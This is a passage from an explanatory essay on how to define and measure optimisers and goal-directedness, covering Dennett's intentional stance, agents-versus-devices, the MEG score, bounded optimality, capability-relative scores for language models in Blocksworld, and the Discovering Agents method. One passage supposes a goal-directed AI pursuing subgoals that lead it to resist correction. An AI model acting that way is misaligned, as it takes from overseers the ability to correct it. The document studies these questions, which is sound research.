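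High performance in any one environment shows nothing about structure, because a large enough table can come as close as we like to the best possible performance there. Growth is more informative. A table has a finite number of rows, so it can mention only some finite number k of tasks. Whenever the machine's input isn't in the table, the policy takes the same default action. Each task contributes at most 1 to the total, so in the nth environment:

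performance of the table ≤ k + performance of always taking the default action

For example, suppose a table lists 1,000 tasks and its default action fails on all others. The table can succeed on at most 1,000 tasks, so a policy that succeeds on half of all tasks will succeed on more once there are more than 2,000.

A policy can't be a look-up table if its performance grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action. So at least two of its actions must each be its response to infinitely many inputs. If only one were, a table could list the finitely many exceptions and use that action as the default. The machine that runs the policy has finitely many states, so it can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states. For each of these two actions, it must contain a loop that it can go round any number of times before ending on that action.

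This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but the structure is very slight. A machine with two states can have it, by going left if the last symbol it read was 0 and right if it was 1. The proof doesn't require a world model, a planner or values. It also assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, and it doesn't apply where some single action does as well as anything else. A blocked agent can be in this position. If every task is impossible, every policy's total stays at zero and no policy outgrows the constant ones, so we can't use the proof to infer anything about their internal structure.

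### Disagreement about what counts as structure

The parts on Altair's list can be hard to find. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a program that starts with a plan and repeatedly samples possible world models. It adjusts the plan a little to suit each model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as a program that first builds a world model and then plans with it. But it never stores an overall picture of the world, so someone reading its machine code might struggle to separate modelling from planning.

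Wentworth's version of the problem requires the parts to be separate. He describes search as a module that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest of the system. Altair is more permissive, since Dovetail allows a world model to be mixed with a planning strategy. Dovetail would measure an agent by its distance from an ideal one, but says there won't be a single ideal agent, so the commenter's program might be close to one ideal and far from another. The program uses more computation than the separated version, and the commenter suggests it would be interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning apart. Such a result would be a reason to expect separate parts in systems with limited computing power, though not in every possible agent.

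Look-up tables raise a different objection. If a table and a planner always take the same actions, it seems odd to call only the planner an optimiser. Defenders of the structural view accept this result because they use "optimiser" to describe internal structure, not behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the same distinction between mechanism and behaviour for automata. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states where a deterministic one has only one. A deterministic machine can still behave like a nondeterministic one by emulating it, though its own mechanism remains deterministic.

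Look-up tables are unlikely to rival planners in complicated environments because the tables would be too large, but this defence fails in simple or blocked environments. The mouse that follows the smell of cheese needs a table with only two rows, one for each side the smell might come from. A planning program would almost certainly be longer, so a strict enough limit on length would exclude the planner and keep the table. In a sealed box, a table needs only one row for each time step, because no observations distinguish one history from another. A limit on length is therefore least useful in blocked environments, where we most want to tell a planner from an imitation.

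### The case for starting from behaviour

Adam Shimi argues in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that we ultimately care about a range of possible behaviours. For instance, we may worry that a goal-directed system would pursue subgoals that lead it to resist correction. He notes that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce the right behaviour. He thinks we should first work out what goal-directed systems do, since otherwise we won't know which structures to look for.

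Hubinger agrees that behaviour in new situations is what matters, and wants to examine internals to predict it. The disagreement is mostly about whether structure defines an optimiser or only provides evidence about one. This may matter little for the program in the box, since Shimi could also call it goal-directed if his range of behaviours includes what it would do after someone reconnected its cables. The two positions differ more clearly on a lookup table that matched a planner in every possible situation, though no finite table could do this if the situations were unlimited.

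### Values that never affect anything

A structural definition also has to explain what makes an inner part a representation of values. Suppose a program stores the number 3 next to "cheese" and 0 next to "no cheese". The program prefers cheese if its planner picks the option with the highest number, but prefers no cheese if its planner picks the lowest. The numbers alone therefore don't amount to values, and a file of numbers that no other part of the program reads isn't a set of values.

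One can reply that the boxed program's values still affect which plan it picks. If we swapped the two numbers, a working planner would pick a different plan, even though neither plan would have any effect outside the box. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar tests, which intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, find technical and conceptual problems both with looking for goals in internal states and with inferring them from behaviour, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

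Swapping the numbers would show that the program prefers one stored symbol to another, but not that the symbol stands for cheese. A mouse that ate cheese before someone sealed it in has a history that connects its inner states to cheese, but a program that has always been in the box does not. If the symbol's meaning depends on what the programmer meant by it, then the program's structure alone doesn't determine what it is optimising for. The programmer could also be mistaken, as in Tugby's example of a weapon whose mechanism directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

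## The view that an optimiser is whatever is best predicted as one

It may be impossible to identify a program's goal from its inner parts, but an observer can still check whether assuming a goal helps to predict what the program does. The philosopher Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that having certain beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable when those beliefs and desires are attributed to you. On the corresponding view of optimisers, a system is an optimiser to the extent that attributing a goal to it predicts its behaviour.

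### The intentional stance

Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

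These predictions needn't be exact. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Assuming that our opponent wants to win therefore narrows the possibilities a good deal, even if it doesn't single out one move.

The stance can handle some blocked agents because it allows for false beliefs. We start by assuming that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available, and we attribute a false belief only if we can explain how it arose. An easy case is Alice, who destroys paintings by pressing a button that everyone has told her creates them. We can predict that she will press it from her liking for paintings and her false belief. If we assumed instead that she wanted to destroy paintings, we would predict the same presses, but that wish doesn't fit what people have told her, and we would wrongly predict that she would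 carry on if she learned the truth.

An obvious objection is that we can treat anything as a rational agent. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. If it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that we gain no predictive power by treating the lectern as an agent, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its desire to fit. The same reply applies to the suggestion that a mouse in a sealed box is a perfect optimiser for being stuck there.

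Dennett also offers an account of what makes a stored symbol stand for cheese. He points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to one. Its states concern the temperature of a room only because someone has attached it to a thermometer and a boiler. As a system gains more senses and more ways of acting, it becomes harder to find another environment in which it would work, and so harder to reinterpret its states. If this is right, cutting the cables of a very simple program leaves little reason to say that its states are about one thing rather than another, though a more elaborate program might still be suited to only one kind of world.

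### Weighing agents against devices

If a simple mechanical rule predicts a system's behaviour just as well as a goal does, the goal has added little. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by a rule that takes its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Each description gives some probability to the actions that an observer saw. A weighted average over many possible devices gives D, the probability of those actions if the system is a device. A weighted average over many possible goals gives G, their probability if it is an agent. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

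probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

A falling stone is a device on this account, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("heat when it is too cold") and the goal-based one ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level without tree search, and it is much easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights. Orseau and colleagues therefore see a strong case for treating it as an agent, whereas Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't call it an optimiser unless it turned out to be searching internally.

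Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices based each move on the previous move and the kind of cell in front of them. The possible agents headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, making mistakes at some rate. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps came out as a device, at odds of hundreds of millions to one. One that turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device, though an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls. One that went straight to a balloon came out as an agent, at about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. They explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route.

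Whether something looks like an agent can depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to another balloon. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents have only a single goal, but like an agent if the observer allowed that they occasionally change goals.

The calculation depends on how well a goal predicts each step, not on whether the triangle ever reaches it. Being blocked can still count against the triangle being an agent if the possible agents all know the layout of the grid, as they did in these tests. Suppose walls seal off all four balloons and the triangle pushes against the same wall ten times. An agent that knew it had no route would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so each push has a probability of at most 1/4, and all ten together at most one in a million. The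 average over devices adapts to the repetition, giving 1/4 to the first push, 2/5 to the second, 3/6 to the third and so on, which multiplies out to 1/286. The odds are therefore more than 3,600 to 1 that the triangle is a device.

An observer can predict the ten pushes much better by modelling the system as an agent that mistakenly expects the wall to give way, since such an agent would keep pushing. The general version of the framework includes such agents, because it allows agents to have imperfect models of their environment and to learn from what happens. An observer who leaves them out will tend to wrongly classify an agent with false beliefs as a device.

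### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a set of devices. To calculate their score, MEG, they list every average utility that some policy could achieve in the environment and, for each level, find the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. This policy describes an agent that is exactly that good at pursuing the goal and otherwise as random as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the actual agent does, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess from its accuracy. Because the list covers every level of success, a clumsy agent can also count as goal-directed.

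In symbols, the score of a policy π for a given utility function is:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximally random policies, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each decision. E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

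The mouse smells which side the cheese is on and moves once. Its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability m has an average utility of 2m − 1. The most random policy with that average heads for the cheese with probability m on either side, so there is one candidate policy for each m from 0 to 1.

Suppose the actual mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. A candidate that gives this move probability m has an average log probability of 0.8 ln m + 0.2 ln(1 − m). This is highest at m = 0.8, where it equals −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the candidate with m = 1 predicts it perfectly and has an average log probability of 0, so the mouse scores 0.69 nats.

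A mouse that always goes left is as predictable as one that follows the smell, but it scores zero for cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, so the best candidate is the one with m = 1/2, which predicts no better than a uniform guess. A mouse that always flees the smell scores 0.69, the same as one that follows it, because the candidate with m = 0 predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They mention that one could give a negative sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

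When an agent makes several decisions in a fully observed environment, each candidate chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes the utility that the agent can expect later. The number β measures how rational the candidate is. A candidate with β = 0 acts randomly, and as β grows, the candidate comes closer to always taking the best action. The best predictor is the candidate whose average utility equals the actual agent's.

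Searching over β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If we fixed β at 1, a mouse that always found the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with +2 and −2. It would seem more goal-directed only because we had doubled the utilities. With the search, it scores 0.69 in both cases.

MEG has no counterpart to the device hypothesis, so a thermostat that always heats when the room is too cold can score highly for keeping the room warm, even though a simple rule describes it equally well.

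### When the score is zero or has a low ceiling

MEG is zero if the agent can't affect its goal, because every policy then achieves the same average utility. The most random policy with that average is uniform guessing, so it is the only candidate for predicting the agent's actions. MEG subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess from the candidate's accuracy, and here the two are equal. The mouse in the sealed box therefore scores zero for cheese whatever it does.

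Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether this result applies to their example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. Even if they do, the calculation gives zero, because every policy has the same average utility.

The score cannot exceed the sum, over all the agent's decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A single choice between two passages adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so ten such choices add at most 6.9 nats. A decision with only one available action adds nothing, because ln 1 is zero. An agent reaches the maximum if its policy is the single best or the single worst. An obstacle can therefore lower the score by making outcomes depend less on the agent's choices or by taking choices away. An opponent's interference, a shut door or a blocked nose can do this without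 changing what the mouse wants.

MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. Their main worry is that researchers may not think to measure the variable an agent is pursuing, but the warning also applies to an agent whose environment gives it no chance to reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in a maze without cheese, so scoring zero there doesn't show that the mouse isn't goal-directed.

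This caveat is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the predictive view. If having a goal meant only that the goal predicts the agent's behaviour in its present environment, the sealed mouse would not have the goal of finding cheese. To say that it may still have that goal, we have to count predictions about other circumstances, such as what the mouse would do if someone opened the box. MEG doesn't count them, because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent actually meets. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could separate true goals from spurious ones by checking whether they still predict behaviour after someone changes the environment.

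### Why success in a harder environment is stronger evidence

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and aims for the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two. At each move, the wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

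In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that usually took the best action but sometimes chose randomly. Its MEG score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 when it chose randomly a tenth of the time and 0.2 when it did so half the time, and fell to nearly zero as its actions became more random still. They also calculated an unknown-utility version of MEG, which uses whichever goal over the states best predicts the agent. That score fell from 26.1 to about 0.1 over the whole range of randomness.

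A score of 2.4 seems low for an agent that acts well nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that a random step beside the cliff can greatly reduce its utility. The best predictor must have the same average utility as the agent, so in a dangerous environment a few accidents can match a fairly competent agent with a candidate that acts almost at random.

A second experiment varied the size of the goal region, using agents that always acted optimally. The score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by saying that more policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

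Suppose a mouse in a maze has to pass four junctions with two exits each, and only one of the 16 routes leads to cheese. A mouse that always takes that route scores 4 ln 2, or about 2.8 nats. If someone puts cheese at both exits of the last junction, the last turn no longer matters, and the same behaviour scores 3 ln 2, or about 2.1 nats. If every route leads to cheese, or none does, the score is zero. Greater difficulty strengthens the evidence only while the agent's choices still affect whether it reaches its goal.

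In the second experiment, the unknown-utility score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, whatever the size of the goal region. The optimal agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour well. With a single goal square, the search found a score of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the known reward. The search should score at least as high as any goal it could have chosen, but MacDermott and colleagues represented possible goals with a neural network, which guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

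### Dependence on the observer

A critic can object that all these verdicts depend on the observer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge, and MEG depends on which variables a researcher includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises the point, arguing that an observer has to draw a boundary around the agent and decide how to tell whether the agent is the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. These choices make up a reference frame, and the paper describes them as arbitrary.

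One of its examples is a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C. We could call this its goal, just as we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer therefore needs a further principle to exclude empty goals. This could be a preference for simple goals, or Dennett's test of whether the goal helps with prediction.

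MEG excludes the zero reward function, because every policy has the same average reward under it and so scores zero. The broken thermostat is harder to exclude because, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, every deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by using target variables that leave out the actions, but someone still has to choose those variables.

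Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals lead to the same behaviour in the maze. They conclude that a measure like MEG shows how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

One reply is that a verdict can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but there is a correct answer in each case. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the environment, the policy and the utility function will get the same MEG. Dennett defends the intentional stance in much the same way, arguing that we are free to adopt it or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that we should stop asking whether a system is an agent,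 and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one given the information we have.

To show that the facts are objective, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test for whether a system contains a pattern. A short program must be enough to interpret the system as containing it, which makes it harder to force a pattern onto a system that lacks it.

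Some dependence on the observer can also be avoided. An earlier method for finding agents in causal models, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues published in 2023, requires the user to label certain variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that this method finds an agent in their mouse example only when the labels are included, though the causal structure is essentially the same without them. MEG gives the same score in both cases.

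The researcher still has to choose a target variable, and the choice matters a great deal for blocked agents. Suppose a pane of glass separates a mouse from the cheese, and the mouse always goes to the side where the cheese is. It scores zero for eating the cheese, which it can't affect, but 0.69 for being on the same side as the cheese, which it can. A researcher who recorded only whether the mouse ate would miss its most telling behaviour. If the mouse is in a sealed box instead, it scores zero for every variable outside the box, because it can't affect anything there.

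## The view that optimising means doing the best one can

The Go program AlphaGo beat some of the world's best human players, but it would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program. Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, thinks AlphaGo would still be aiming to win against AlphaZero, just as a poor player who usually loses is still trying to win. He accepts Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming the goal helps predict its behaviour, but he rejects the further assumption that a system with a goal will reach it. Some competence may still be necessary, because if someone plays badly enough, we start to doubt that they are trying to win.

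On this view, we should compare what an agent does only with what it could have done. The hard part is deciding what it could have done.

### Closeness to a trained policy

Shimi's answer relies on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to collect more reward. He treats a goal as a set of states and gives a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others. He then considers every policy that training on this reward could produce, including the clumsy ones from early in training. The closer a system's policy is to one of these, the more focused the system is on the goal. We can measure the distance between two deterministic policies by counting the situations in which they choose different actions. Training that rewarded winning helped to produce AlphaGo, so AlphaGo is highly focused on winning, whoever it plays.

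The main difficulty is deciding how much training to require. A training run can start from any policy. If we allow runs with no training steps, then every policy is the product of training, and a program that resigns on its first move is as focused on winning as AlphaGo.

Shimi suggests requiring enough training to update the estimated value of every state at least once. A commenter objects that a program that had visited every state in Go would be extremely capable, so this requirement would bring back the competence Shimi wanted to set aside. But if training can update a state's value without visiting it, the requirement may be too easy to meet. Shimi agrees that the requirement is unconvincing but can't suggest a replacement.

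Requiring a minimum amount of training would not help with the mouse in the sealed box. The mouse never reaches the cheese, so the reward is always 0 and no amount of training favours one policy over another. Every policy therefore counts as fully focused on the cheese, whereas MEG, which scores how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, is zero for every policy.

The same commenter suggests calculating focus in many environments and taking the lowest value. A mouse that wanders at random would then have low focus, because in an open maze its policy would be far from any trained policy. Taking the lowest value avoids Legg and Hutter's problem of how to weight the environments, but someone still has to decide which environments to include.

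### The best program a machine could run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the other programs that its machine could run. They begin with perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. No program on an ordinary computer can choose the best move fast enough to play tournament chess this way. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time.

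They therefore define a bounded-optimal program as the best one available to a given machine:

best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the average utility that M gets in them when it runs l. At least one program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected results against grandmasters, even if those results are poor.

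Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can choose a bin in three ways, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If letters arrive every eight seconds, the best program uses the slowest method and earns 0.7 per letter. If they arrive every six seconds, the slowest method never finishes in time, and the best program earns 0.5. So a sorter that earns 0.5 is doing its best when it has six seconds per letter, but not when it has eight. If letters arrive every second, no method finishes in time, and a program that never tries to read an address is as good as any other.

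This standard can be stricter than Shimi's. If AlphaGo's computer could also run the stronger AlphaZero, AlphaGo would not be bounded-optimal, however focused it was on winning. Russell and Subramanian are mainly interested in what a designer should build, and they treat the utility function as external to the agent. A designer falls short by installing one program when a better one was available, but it is less clear that the installed program itself falls short.

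The computer scientist Sanmay Das supports bounded optimality as a design goal, but he points out that we do not yet know how to choose the set of problems the agent should expect to face. Even once we have chosen them, finding the best program is usually intractable. We may therefore know that an agent failed without knowing whether any program could have succeeded on its machine.

### A score relative to capability

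Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid searching through all possible programs by estimating what a particular agent can do. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it with a capability-relative score:

score = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing actions uniformly at random, and R* is the best average result that any policy with the agent's level of capability could achieve. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, 0 if it does only as well as random action, and less than 0 if it does worse. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated the agent's capabilities.

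Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and random choices produce towers that average 15 cm. A weak agent that averages 16 cm, the best it can do, scores (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1. A stronger agent that could average 17 cm but only averages 16.5 cm scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. The weaker agent scores higher because it makes fuller use of its abilities, even though its towers are shorter.

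The score also gives a sensible result for the thermostat in the cold room. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater can warm the room to 10 °C at most, and switching it on and off at random would give an average of about 2.5 °C. The thermostat reaches the 10 °C maximum, so it scores (10 − 2.5) / (10 − 2.5) = 1, although the room never gets near its target of 20 °C. But on Flint's definition, the thermostat and room are no longer an optimising system.

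### Language models stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues calculated this score for eight large language models, which they queried in March and April 2025. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google DeepMind. Each model acted in Blocksworld, a simulated world of toy blocks, by writing commands such as "measure a" or "stack a on b". There were three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but a model could take any number of measurements and average them.

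There were four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** choose such a division and build it, with a 20% chance that the environment replaces any action with a random one and a 20% chance that it adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.
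- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' capability by testing them on the parts of each task separately. They asked the models to estimate one block's height, list possible pairs of towers, calculate the height of the lower tower, pick the best pair from a list, or build a specified pair. They then simulated how well each model would do on a whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in isolation.

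For Information Gathering, the simulation adds errors from a model's own height estimates to the true heights, then picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose three blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.2 cm high and the errors are −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3. The estimates are then 8.8, 8.1 and 8.5, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks and builds a tower of 17.2 cm instead of the possible 17.5. R* is the average of 10,000 such simulations, so it allows for the model's inaccuracy.

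Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Models often took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any more.

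Plan and Execute shows most clearly how an obstructive environment affects the score. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly. The separate building test included the same random disturbances, so they lowered the estimate of what a model could achieve as well as its actual result. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower.

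The length of the conversation does not fully explain why the models did worse on whole tasks. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its estimated capability.

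### The falling tower

Everitt and colleagues also tested how models respond to a setback. They asked each model to stack 15 blocks into one tower, which fell at a preset height. The model was told that strong winds were the cause, and it could either stop or start again. In an earlier trial from September 2024, a GPT-4 model that was not among the eight stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, reasoning that the wind might make building infeasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, but the model started again and stacked all 15.

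Apart from the Gemini models, models that built higher towers also had higher capability-relative scores. But persistence is not always a sign of doing one's best. A builder who expects the wind to knock down every tower loses little by stopping, and if the task penalised effort, stopping could be the better choice. Everitt and colleagues raise a related worry about a test that counts how many times a model measures a block. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may be due to that repetition rather than determination.

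### What the scores assume

The estimate of capability depends on the models trying harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model is equally careless on both, its carelessness lowers R* and is scored as inability. Everitt and colleagues argue that the results support their assumption, because otherwise the models would have seemed fully goal-directed, or the length of the conversation would have explained the drop. Their argument shows that the models tried less hard on the larger tasks, but not that they tried as hard as they could on the small ones.

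A model also has to understand how the parts fit together, because otherwise a low score may only reflect poor planning. The records of the runs suggest that the models nearly always understood this, though on three tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. The score measures only how well a model achieves the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may be using its abilities to keep its answers short, even if this makes the tower worse.

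Developers have since released much more capable models than these eight, so the scores describe models of early 2025. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on mazes up to 15 squares wide. A smaller proportion of its moves were optimal in mazes that were larger or had more walls. But Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best possible route, not with the best it was capable of. As they point out, consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

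Another of their tests separates the two a little better. They gave the model two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and compared its behaviour in the same maze without the key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and in 76% without it. The difference in success is small, but the mazes were equally hard, so difficulty alone can't explain why the model's behaviour changed when the key was there.

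### Agents that would have acted differently

A system can also do as well as possible by accident. If the thermostat's switch jammed on, the thermostat would still score 1 in the cold room, because keeping the heater on is the best policy there. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as possible, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

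Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent on this definition, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Neither the jammed thermostat nor a working one is an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the jammed thermostat would stay on, and the working one would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was too cold. But a thermostat and its designers together can count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process of training a policy as an agent, but not the finished policy if it can no longer learn.

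In their own example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It chooses left or right, moves that way with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left does so with probability 0.3. If p falls to 0.25, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. This change of policy is evidence that it was choosing right to get the cheese.

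When p is exactly 0.5, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it chooses. Its choice makes no difference, as in the sealed box, but it is still an agent because it would choose right if p rose and left if p fell. Kenton and colleagues can therefore call a blocked system an agent without examining its internal parts or adding up its scores in other environments. They only have to ask whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

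They also require an agent to stop responding to changes in its goal once its choices no longer affect that goal. If p is 0.5 and someone moves the cheese, the mouse has no reason to choose differently. A mouse that kept switching sides to follow the cheese, despite knowing its choice made no difference, would fail this part of the test for the goal of getting the cheese. In the falling-tower test, however, continuing after a setback counts as a sign of goal-directedness. The two tests are compatible only if the builder thinks another attempt might succeed.

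The test only works if the agent finds out about the change. A mouse that has always lived in a sealed box won't behave differently if someone opens a door behind it without its noticing. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the situation until the mouse has learned how its actions now work. To prove that their method identifies agents correctly, they also assume that agents always choose optimally and don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. Real agents don't always meet these assumptions, so a failed test may only show that the agent was slow to learn. And the method can't detect a goal that is impossible in every environment, such as finding a fraction whose square is 2, because no change to the agent's surroundings would make one policy better than another.

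### Excusing every failure

The main objection to judging agents by their best efforts is that we can excuse any failure if we define capability narrowly enough. Suppose an agent measures each block only once and builds towers that average 16 cm, when random choices average 15 cm. If we say that the agent could take many measurements and average 17 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. If we say that it cannot measure a block twice, its best possible average is 16 cm and the same behaviour scores 1.

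In the extreme case, we could say that an agent is capable only of the policy it follows. R and R* would then be equal, and every agent that beat random action would score 1. Shimi has the same problem if he requires no training, and so does bounded optimality if we describe a machine so restrictively that it can run only one program. Defining capability too broadly causes the opposite problem. If we compare a chess program with perfect play, every real program falls short, including the best that its computer could run.

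Everitt and colleagues would reply that an evaluator should measure capability separately, not infer it from the failure it is meant to explain. This makes some excuses testable. If they had watched GPT-4o only on Plan and Execute, they might have concluded that it was bad at building towers, but the separate building test showed that it wasn't. However, this works only for abilities that the agent shows on some task. If an agent never measures a block twice on any task, an evaluator can't tell whether it is able to.

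Definitions of capability also don't help when no policy can beat random action. In that case no policy can do worse either, because random action averages over all of them. R, R₀ and R* are then equal, so the score is zero divided by zero. It is therefore undefined for the mouse in the sealed box.

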